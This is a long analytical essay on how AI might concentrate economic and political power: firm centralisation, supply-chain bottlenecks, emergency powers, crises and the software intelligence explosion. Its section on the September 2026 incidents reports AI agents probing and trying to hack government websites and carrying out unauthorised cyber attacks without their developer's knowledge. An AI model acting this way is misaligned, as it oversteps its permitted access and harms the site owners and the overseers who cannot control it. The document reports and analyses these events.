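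*The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives an example in which a wholesaler and a retailer each know something essential, so they split the income equally. Each gains 3/32 of a unit after the cost of their effort, for a total of 3/16. Then the wholesaler acquires data that reveal local demand as well as the retailer could. It no longer has to bargain, so it pays the retailer only enough to cover the cost of the work. The total gain rises by a third, to 1/4, but the wholesaler takes all of it and the retailer's gain falls to zero. An economy could therefore become more productive as it centralised, while most of the people in it lost income and influence.

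### Have computers already centralised firms?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops, used a central computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

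Large firms have also gained market share. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of sales in the 1970s and have over 40 percent today. Across the American private sector, the average share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that spend heavily on information technology have grown, more in sales than in staff.

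How strong this trend looks depends on how researchers define a market. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cites research that found concentration rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. This can happen when a national chain opens in a town, because its national share grows while local shoppers may have one more shop to choose from. The study also cites research that found concentration in the typical narrow product market declined between 1994 and 2019.

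Shoppers may later have fewer stores to choose from after a large retailer arrives. Walmart took in $10 million in its first full year in Independence, Iowa, in 1985, while total retail sales in the town rose by only $2.1 million. A dozen local businesses closed over the next four years, according to Brynjolfsson and Benzell.

The Mrs. Fields and Walmart examples are better evidence for the model than rising market shares, because they concern who makes decisions. Market shares can rise for many other reasons, including lax merger policy. Almost all of this evidence predates modern AI. When Anthropic let an AI model run a small shop in 2025, it made some very bad decisions and lost money.

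### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that would still favour local control. Some decisions depend on touch or on reading a face, and AI trained on past data can fail in rare cases. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. Legislators may block mergers, require human doctors and pilots, or force companies to share data. People may also prefer a human judge.

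Periods of upheaval also favour people who can respond quickly to local events. Hayek thought that economic problems arose only when circumstances changed, and the shift to an automated economy would change a great deal. Central control might therefore be least efficient while someone was trying to establish it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy. In workshop slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) answer "maybe" to the suggestion that AI could strengthen local decision-makers as much as headquarters, and point to tests in which a single AI agent did better than a group of agents. Those tests have little bearing on ownership, because the number of agents doesn't determine how many companies own them.

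In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could also spread knowledge outwards from the centre. The headquarters of a café franchise has much tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions follow the company manual. An independent restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain. In the model, this would raise α. An increase from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise the threshold for central ownership from 1.6 to 3.4.

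Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could move in this direction, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where coordination matters a lot and managers can do little alone. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will raise λ or α faster, and neither estimates either number.

Goldfarb's other argument is that AI may spread quickly. By late 2024, 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, which they had adopted faster than personal computers or the internet. Goldfarb also points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which handle payments and logistics for millions of small sellers who still make their own business decisions. However, a platform's owner sets its fees and can remove sellers, so power can still be concentrated even when many people make their own decisions.

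Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support conclusions about socialism. A café chain that plans centrally still buys flour and hires staff at prices set in outside markets. A planner who owned everything would lose those prices, as Mises argued in 1920. For this reason, Zou (2025) argues in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that AI planning works best inside a competitive market economy. A planner for the whole economy would also have to get people to report truthfully and stop them from gaming its targets.

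These objections are strong against the claim that AI would make a planned economy efficient, but weaker against the possibility of a single actor holding power. The Soviet Union ran a wasteful planned economy for some six decades, and a singleton would have no richer rivals to overtake it. A ruler could leave restaurants and clothing to the market and control only computing, energy and weapons. A ruler who delegates decisions can also keep the power to take them back.

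### Who owns the AI supply chain?

The economics of AI production may favour large owners even if most other decisions stay local. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while copying it costs almost nothing. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $10 to serve each customer. With 10 million customers the average cost is $110, and with 100 million it is $20, so a smaller company with an equally good model cannot match the price. Brynjolfsson and Benzell add that leading researchers like to work together, and that AI is increasingly useful for developing AI. Economies of scale are limited, however, because every answer uses chips and electricity, so a company with more customers also needs more data centres.

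Akimitsu measures how concentrated each layer of the supply chain was, using data as of July 2026 and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to assess mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

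| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top company) | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
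| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Lithography machines print the circuits on chips, and packaging joins the processor to its memory. Nvidia has about 86 percent of the market for AI accelerators, which are specialised chips. That share implies a concentration index of at least 7,400, though Akimitsu doesn't give one for this market.

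Regulators focus most on models and cloud computing, yet these are the least concentrated layers. The concentration figure for models may be too low because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models. Its customers are probably less attached to one supplier than most AI users.

Frontier model development has become more concentrated by country, but not by developer. An index based on developers' nationality rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, while the index for individual developers stayed near 500. Of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American organisations released 68. Nearly all of the many competing companies are subject to the authority of the Chinese or American government.

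A company or country that controls a bottleneck can stop others from producing. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a steep price rise would hardly matter to a chip maker, but a complete cutoff could halt production.

In the AI chip supply chain, stopping other companies is much easier than replacing them. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines but no chips. TSMC depends on those machines, and the builders of AI accelerators also need memory from South Korean and American firms. The owner of any one bottleneck can block production, but different companies own them. To control the whole chain, one actor would have to take over several of these companies or build substitutes for them.

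Some bottlenecks could also weaken. Gallium occurs in ores that many countries already process, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc operations could yield five times current production. China dominates production because it built the capacity to recover the metal, and because producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. But new refineries take years to build, and a rapid change in AI might be over before they open.

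### Close competition between models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models close to the frontier. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of use in July 2026. If a leading company doubled its prices or refused to serve its critics, many customers could switch to a rival or download an open-weight model, which nobody can take away from them.

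This competition makes it hard to turn a popular model into a lasting monopoly. It protects less against a company that keeps its best system for itself, and the leading companies have stronger, unreleased models. The gap between public models may therefore understate these companies' lead.

Open-weight models spread the knowledge of how to do work more widely than the capacity to do it. Anyone can download these models, but a firm that wants a million AI workers needs data centres to run them, and a few companies own most of that capacity. A new data centre also needs power, and a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a connection to the grid.

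Renting computing power could help small firms by letting them use AI without a data centre of their own. Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can use the same AI and that the owners of computing power rent it to the highest bidder. These assumptions fail if the owners would rather use the chips themselves, or if a government tells them whom to serve.

### Would one owner end up with everything?

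If AI does most of the work, most income will go to the owners of AI and other capital. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the total income from computing power is the amount of computing power multiplied by its rent, whether one person owns all the computers or every citizen owns an equal share.

Suppose capital's share of national income rises from 40 to 90 percent, and the richest 1 percent of people own 35 percent of all capital. If everyone earns the same return on capital, the capital income of the richest 1 percent rises from 14 to 31.5 percent of national income. This would greatly increase inequality, but in the United States this group contains more than two million adults, who compete with one another in business and disagree about politics.

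One owner can become much richer than the rest only if their wealth grows faster for a long time. An owner who starts with 1 percent of all capital and increases it by 10 percent a year, while everyone else's grows by 5 percent, would take about 99 years to own half. Much faster economic growth could shorten this considerably, provided the difference in growth rates widened too. The owner would also have to avoid taxes, lawsuits and seizure by the state.

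Control can be more concentrated than ownership. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta with less than a fifth of its shares, because his shares carry extra votes. Millions of people own parts of large companies through pension funds, but the fund managers usually vote on their behalf. A board that commanded an automated workforce could therefore have great power even if the profits went to millions of savers.

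The greater danger may be that the initial distribution of capital becomes permanent. Today someone with no capital can save part of a wage and buy shares or a house. Under full automation, wages might be too low to save from, so people who owned nothing would have little chance of catching up, and neither would their children.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention social wealth funds and universal dividends as ways to share the income more widely. A national fund could pay every citizen an equal dividend from AI companies, much as Norway saves its oil revenue for the whole population. But whoever appointed the fund's managers might control the country's largest shareholder. Private owners would probably resist the idea, and could spend part of their profits lobbying against it.

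## How crises in automated systems could lead to central control

Private owners and local managers might keep control of an automated economy in ordinary times but lose it in an emergency. Suppose the supermarkets in a country let AI systems order their food and have laid off the buyers who used to do it. One night a faulty update makes the systems cancel thousands of orders. Each chain tries to correct its own orders, which changes what the others can get, and shelves empty within days. The government then requires suppliers to follow a government allocation system, and a year later officials still use it to decide how much milk each town gets.

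This invented example shows each step of the argument. Automation removes spare capacity and human backup, so a small fault does more damage. Similar systems fail at the same time, and the failure spreads faster than local operators can repair it. An authority that can act at machine speed takes over and keeps its new powers after the crisis ends. Unlike a coup, this doesn't require anyone to plan it, although a leader who wanted more power could use the crisis as an excuse. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

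### Why automated systems can fail badly

The sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why careful organisations still have disasters. He looked for two properties in a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. A system has complex interactions if its parts affect one another in ways that the operators did not expect and cannot see at the time. It is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the one before, with little spare time, stock or staff to absorb a mistake. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a lecturer who falls ill can give the lecture next week. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable.

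In 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. Other instruments led the operators to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

Perrow argued that tight coupling favours central control, because there is no time to consult and everyone has to follow a rehearsed plan. But complexity favours local control, because the people nearest the fault may be the only ones who can see that the plan is wrong. He thought no organisation could do both well, and he wanted to abandon nuclear power for that reason. His theory supports the claim that a tightly coupled automated economy would have crises, but it gives little reason to expect that a central authority could end them.

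In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate routine work and leave the rare, difficult cases to a human operator, who then gets too little practice to handle them. After 20 years of automated ordering, a supermarket chain might employ nobody who had ever ordered stock for a region without the system.

Companies and governments can choose to keep backup capacity. Electricity grids have power stations in reserve because regulators require it, and AI could make some kinds of backup cheaper. A hospital cannot pay a second set of doctors to wait for an emergency, but it might be able to afford a second AI system from another supplier. Competition discourages this, because a company that pays for backup it rarely uses has higher costs than one that doesn't.

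### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented failure of this kind lasted less than half an hour on the American stock market. Staff of the two main financial regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it, and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their official report's summary.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, while the first 75,000 contracts in a similar earlier sale, which the company had handled partly by hand, took more than five hours.

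High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. This raised trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. The price fell about 3 percent in the four minutes from 2:41. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 percent, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

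At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms had built their trading programs to pause after sharp price moves so managers could check what was happening, and many of these programs paused at about the same time. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but their staff could follow only a few shares while volume rose almost tenfold. With hardly any buyers or sellers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

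Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. The main indices, which had fallen 5 to 6 percent in minutes, closed about 3 percent down on the day. After the close, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

The crash closely fits the early part of the argument. A pause that was sensible for one firm did harm when many firms paused together, and human traders could not make up for the lost trading. Diagnosis was also slow. American prosecutors took almost five years to charge a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that added to the selling that afternoon.

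The remedy is a poor example of a crisis leading to central control. An exchange did act at machine speed, but it followed a rule it had written in advance, and its control lasted five seconds. It did not set prices or take over any firm. The SEC then extended the idea by introducing trading halts for each share in the S&P 500, and the whole market now stops if the index falls far enough in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. The halts can also cause problems. On one morning in August 2015, nearly 1,300 of them left traders unable to work out what many investment funds were worth. Even so, they show that a central safeguard can be fast without giving anyone much discretion.

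### When many systems fail at once

Shared software makes simultaneous failures far more likely. Suppose ten banks each use an AI system that fails badly on one day in 1,000. If the systems are unrelated, the chance that all ten will fail on the same day is negligible. If all ten banks use the same model, with the same flaw, their systems will fail together about once every three years.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next few days. Although the failure spread much faster than anyone could repair it, the repair was mostly local, and no government took control of an airline or a hospital.

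AI use is probably spread across too many companies' models for one faulty model to stop a whole economy. A failure in a large cloud company's data centres might do more damage. Different models could also make the same mistake if their developers trained them on similar data. In the 2010 flash crash, trading firms ran different programs, but many stopped trading at about the same time because their programs had similar rules about when to stop.

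A trading halt works because a stock market can safely stop for five seconds, or even a day, but a power grid has to match supply and demand continuously. On 28 April 2025 the Spanish grid lost about 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Grid operators restarted the system in stages and had restored almost all of it by the next morning. Spain's government took over emergency management in the regions that asked it to, and gave it back within days. The argument for lasting central control depends on a failure in an essential service that is harder to end than this blackout was.

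Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, argues that crises rarely create new forms of government and more often put existing plans into effect. It therefore wants governments to prepare emergency powers before an AI crisis occurs. These powers would take effect automatically under defined conditions and let officials demand data quickly or temporarily restrict a system, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. Chatham House also wants developers to build circuit breakers and off-switches into AI systems.

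Emergency rules written in calm conditions should be better than rules improvised during a blackout. But powers that take effect automatically remove one point at which somebody could refuse, so it matters a great deal who defines the triggering conditions and who reports that they have been met.

### Rozenshtein's AI emergency

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, applies the argument to the American presidency in his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). He describes five ways AI could enlarge a president's power. AI could create emergencies, allow the government to enforce every law against everyone, flood the public with official messages, hide military decisions behind both secrecy and software that nobody can explain, and apply the president's preferences to millions of decisions across the civil service. He thinks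 none of this requires AI more advanced than existing systems or those expected within a few years.

In his example, a foreign enemy uses AI to attack the power grid, the banks or the water supply. Within hours the president invokes three sources of authority:

- the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency;
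- the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers;
- the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution, which Lincoln claimed when he blockaded Southern ports in the Civil War.

AI then monitors network traffic, screens financial transactions and checks that infrastructure companies are complying. The attack may be over in 48 hours, but Rozenshtein expects the monitoring to continue and to be available for the next emergency.

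He argues that the usual checks would fail because a president can act before Congress reacts, classification hides the details, and judges generally defer to presidents who cite national security. Past emergencies ended when wars ended and panics passed. If AI lets enemies attack cheaply and constantly, the emergency may never end. The president's own AI systems might also decide what counts as a threat.

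Another of Rozenshtein's examples suggests that speed may not always favour one ruler. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign AI probes the controls of the eastern power grid. An American military system detects it in 30 milliseconds, chooses a counterattack in less than a second, and disrupts the enemy's networks within three minutes. An officer hears about it at 3:51, and the president finds out at breakfast. Both Congress and the president have lost control of the decision. Power has moved to whoever wrote the system's rules, who may be engineers and officers who could not have predicted what it would do. A president could use such a system to concentrate power only by controlling the rules beforehand.

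### How the three laws have held up

Rozenshtein cited President Trump's tariffs as an example of what IEEPA allowed. On 20 February 2026, four months after the lecture, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The disputed tariffs included 10 percent on imports from every trading partner and up to 145 percent on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

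The ruling counts against the claim that judges defer almost automatically. But it came about a year after importers started paying the tariffs, which would be far too late in a 48-hour crisis. It also did not end the declared emergencies. The president had declared an emergency over Cuba and put tariffs on countries that supplied Cuba with oil. After the ruling he withdrew those tariffs but kept the emergency in place, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

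The US government has rarely used the Defense Production Act against AI companies. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In September 2026, Trump said that the act and other existing laws already gave the government enough power to deal with AI threats. Phillips (2026) noted in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that nobody had tested such laws on frontier models and that the act was due to expire in December.

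A president can use the act as leverage without invoking it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relays a November 2026 Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders considered using the act to press Nvidia's board to take back Jensen Huang, who had lost his post as chief executive. The act gives the president no say over a company's staff, but an official told the Washington Post that the government could have forced Nvidia to switch production to less profitable military work. A Pentagon official denied that anyone had proposed this, and Huang did return. If the report is accurate, officials considered using an emergency law to gain leverage in a dispute unrelated to shortages.

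Article II is the least certain of the three. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he gave the mills back. Rozenshtein mentions this case as an exception to the usual deference. It matters here because Truman tried to take over production in wartime without permission from Congress.

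Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could end emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless it renewed them, require its own approval before agencies use very capable AI, and appoint an inspector general for AI with access to secret systems. A president could veto the first two measures. Rozenshtein admits he is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies.

### The incidents of September 2026

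Governments have already had an AI scare that they could have used to claim new powers. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, reported that the agents had accessed public information on two SEC websites, along with census data. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC passwords, reached private information or changed anything. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, reported that the access took place over the summer without the company's knowledge.

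*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, a paper from the independent research lab Transluce (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes two crude hacking attempts, one on an Education Department site and one on Canada's national archives. Both failed. Agents also probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states, sometimes in breach of the sites' rules. Transluce found no case in which the agents obtained non-public information.

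Other incidents that year were worse. In July, OpenAI said two of its models had carried out a cyber attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that another of OpenAI's agents broke into the website of Australia's public health insurance system in June, and that OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

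The White House responded on 29 September with a voluntary accord, signed by President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of their own board review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised that the government would not limit AI development, though the text leaves open making the steps law later. Görgen objects that no public authority will receive the audits or be able to punish a company that breaks the accord.

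The government had an excuse to take control here and did not use it. That counts against the idea that any alarm about AI will push power towards the state. It is weaker evidence about a serious crisis, because the agents did not damage the federal sites and no essential service stopped. Most of the later steps that the argument describes never occurred. If anything, the accord left more authority with a few companies, which is a different kind of concentration.

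The voluntary accord was only part of federal policy. In July the White House had announced a group through which AI developers and essential services would share information about security flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a separate federal framework for AI models as effectively a licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The framework deserves more attention here than the accord because Congress and the courts cannot easily check rules they have not seen.

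### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

The economic historian Robert Higgs developed the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. In his account, government grows steadily until a war or depression leads the public to demand action. Officials take on new powers, often preferring direct orders to taxes because orders hide the cost. When the crisis ends, government shrinks but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. By then, new agencies have clients who want to keep them, courts have approved the new powers, and voters are used to them.

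A government can reuse powers created for one crisis in a later one. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to restrict commerce with Germany. In March 1933 President Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country, although the United States was at peace. In 1977 Congress limited the act to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to cover other emergencies. President Trump later used IEEPA to impose tariffs.

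The ratchet looks weaker when measured by government spending. American federal spending rose from about 10 percent of national output in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, then fell to about 11 percent in 1948, reversing around 95 percent of the wartime increase. The government had also lifted almost all price controls and rationing by 1947. Spending rose again soon afterwards, but the Cold War explains much of that.

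Higgs answers that the range of things a government does matters more than its budget. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages, and they still do. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can nearly always find some wartime measure that survived. Sweden also counts against the theory. It stayed out of both world wars and still built a much larger state than the United States did, so governments can grow a great deal without a ratchet.

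The Defense Production Act supports both views. Congress passed it for the Korean War with seven sets of powers. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of them lapse three years later, including the powers to requisition property and to fix prices and wages. It has renewed the others at least 53 times. The act has always had an expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but Congress has let it lapse only twice in the past 40 years, for less than a year each time.

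The harshest controls under the Defense Production Act disappeared quickly, but presidents have found more uses for the milder ones. They have invoked the Act to obtain ventilators during the pandemic, relieve a shortage of baby formula, and support clean energy and then mining. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence until a wartime law became a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

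Formal emergencies also last a long time. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 still in force in the United States. One dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979, and another has covered foreign cyber attacks since 2015. But most of them support sanctions against foreigners and have little effect on how Americans live, so the number in force is a poor guide to how much power a president has gained at home.

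Monitoring systems may be harder to get rid of than legal powers because they stay useful after a crisis ends. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for conscription and rationing. Police were still demanding them from motorists in 1950, when Clarence Willcock refused to show his. The country's most senior judge criticised the police for using a wartime law in this way, and the government abolished the cards in 1952. AI monitoring would be less visible than an identity card, so fewer people would have the chance to object.

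Studies that compare countries give some support to the fear of abuse. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy had a 4 percent chance of eroding in a normal year, it would have a 7 percent chance in an emergency year, so most emergencies would still pass without this damage. The emergencies may not cause all of the increase, since the unrest that leads a government to declare one can also weaken democracy.

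About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt expected stronger emergency powers to save lives in natural disasters, but found that more people died in disasters of the same severity where constitutions gave the executive more advantages. They think the most likely reason is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

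That result bears on the argument's most questionable assumption, that a central authority would restore order. A government can gain power from a crisis without solving it. But if its intervention fails, voters, courts and local officials have a better case for taking that power back, provided they still can.

### Mass unemployment or a financial crash

An automated economy could also have a crisis even if every machine worked perfectly. Millions of people might lose their wages, or investors might lose the money they had lent to build data centres. The government would step in to support incomes or rescue companies, and could end up deciding who gets what. Speed matters much less here, because slumps unfold over months and legislatures have time to vote.

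James van Geelen and Alap Shah described such a slump in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. They called it a scenario, not a prediction. In it, AI agents first replace services that do tedious work for people, such as travel booking, tax preparation and routine legal advice. Well-paid professionals lose their jobs and move into casual work, which lowers wages for everyone else. These professionals fall behind on their mortgages, and struggling software companies default on their loans. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 falls 38 percent from its peak. Output keeps growing, but van Geelen and Shah call part of it "Ghost GDP" because the money never circulates through the rest of the economy.

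Millions of people viewed the scenario online, and news reports blamed it for a fall in technology and financial shares. The Economist headlined its response *A viral research note on AI gets its economics wrong* (2026), and a Financial Times headline called the economics "extreme and improbable".

The weakness in the idea of Ghost GDP is that, apart from unsold stock, national accounts count output that somebody has paid for, and every payment is somebody's income. If a firm replaces a worker who costs $100,000 with AI that costs $20,000, the other $80,000 goes to customers through lower prices or to owners through higher profits. Demand falls only if the people who gain spend less of the money than the people who lose would have. Suppose workers spend $90 of every $100 they earn and owners spend $50. Moving $100 from workers to owners then cuts consumption by $40, but total demand doesn't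 fall if the owners invest the rest in new data centres or other projects. A slump is possible, but a central bank could cut interest rates and a government could send people money. A lasting collapse in demand would be unlikely while output was growing rapidly.

Even if the scenario came true, its unemployment and stock market losses would have precedents. American unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 and almost 15 percent in April 2020, and the S&P 500 lost more than half its value between 2007 and 2009. In 2020 the government sent cheques to most households and raised unemployment benefits, and it was able to end both within about 18 months because people went back to work.

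Under full automation, workers would not go back to their jobs. If American workers' share of national income fell from 60 to 20 percent and the government made up the difference, it would have to redistribute 40 percent of national income, roughly as much as all levels of American government spend today. The payments would have to continue indefinitely, so the government's larger role would persist even if officials were willing to give up their powers.

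How much power came with those payments would depend on their rules. A president would have little room to reward supporters if the law paid every adult the same amount, but a lot if payments depended on a judgment of each person's needs or conduct. Elected leaders can also change a simple scheme, as Alaska's governor did in 2016 when he cut the state's oil dividend by about half. In either case, the state could take over distribution while companies continued to own and run the factories. If it tried to take over production too, Hayek's objections to central planning would still apply.

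A financial crash could lead more directly to state ownership. The Bank of England has warned that the growing use of debt to fund AI investment could threaten financial stability. A government takeover would be a further step beyond the losses to lenders and investors that the Bank warned about.

Governments took over large companies during the 2008 financial crisis and kept some much longer than others. The United States acquired about 61 percent of General Motors and had sold all its shares by the end of 2013. Britain took 17 years to sell the last of its stake in the Royal Bank of Scotland. The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still under government control more than 15 years after regulators seized them. No leader used these rescues to escape elections or courts.

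Rescuing AI companies could matter more, because the government would gain data centres and models that could also do the work of officials and soldiers. However, the Bank of England worries about a crash that would happen if AI failed to earn the profits investors expect, whereas van Geelen and Shah describe one caused by AI's success at replacing workers. If the government rescued AI companies after the first kind of crash, it would own many computers, but they could not yet run the country for it.

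## How AI that improves AI could widen the leader's lead

A company that owned half the world's AI chips would still face rivals with the other half, whose models might be nearly as good. Cotra (2026) judges in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years.

Cotra works at METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and thinks this closeness might not survive an intelligence explosion.

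### How the loop works

An AI researcher thinks of a change to the way a model learns, writes the code, tests it on a small model and studies the results. If the results hold up, the change goes into the next large training run. AI systems already do most of the coding at the leading companies and some of the other steps. If they speed up this work, the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the work on its successor.

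Better software also increases the number of AI workers. When researchers get the same answers with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model, and a company can use the extra copies for research. This version of the loop needs no new data centres or chip factories, which take years to build. Researchers call the result a software intelligence explosion.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour. That labour, combined with computing power for experiments, increases research effort. More effort produces more capable AI. A weakness in any link could stop progress from accelerating, and most of the technical objections concern one of these links.

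### When progress accelerates

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency, the amount of useful work that software gets out of a chip. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which then more than doubles efficiency again. If each doubling of effort less than doubles efficiency, progress continues but keeps slowing.

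Researchers call this yield r, and commonly estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). If inputs double every year while efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

A standard equation from the economics of innovation explains why r matters:

g = R^λ / A^β

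Here g is the growth rate of software efficiency, R is research effort and A is the efficiency already reached. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up research. It is usually below 1, because two teams may try the same idea. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If R grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as R, so r equals λ/β.

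With full automation and a fixed supply of chips, R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then depends on A raised to the power λ − β, so it increases over time only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after automation takes four months. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 29 percent less time than the one before, so the next three take 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months. The equation implies that efficiency would become infinite in just under 14 months, but it must fail before then because there is a limit to what software can get out of a chip. If r is 0.5, the doublings take 4, 8 and 16 months, and progress keeps slowing.

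This simple condition doesn't account for the chips researchers need to test their ideas, and adding AI researchers would not add chips. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45 (reported in Tadepalli 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). If software improves while chips stay fixed, only the labour term grows. The condition for acceleration then becomes 0.55 × r > 1, so r has to exceed about 1.8.

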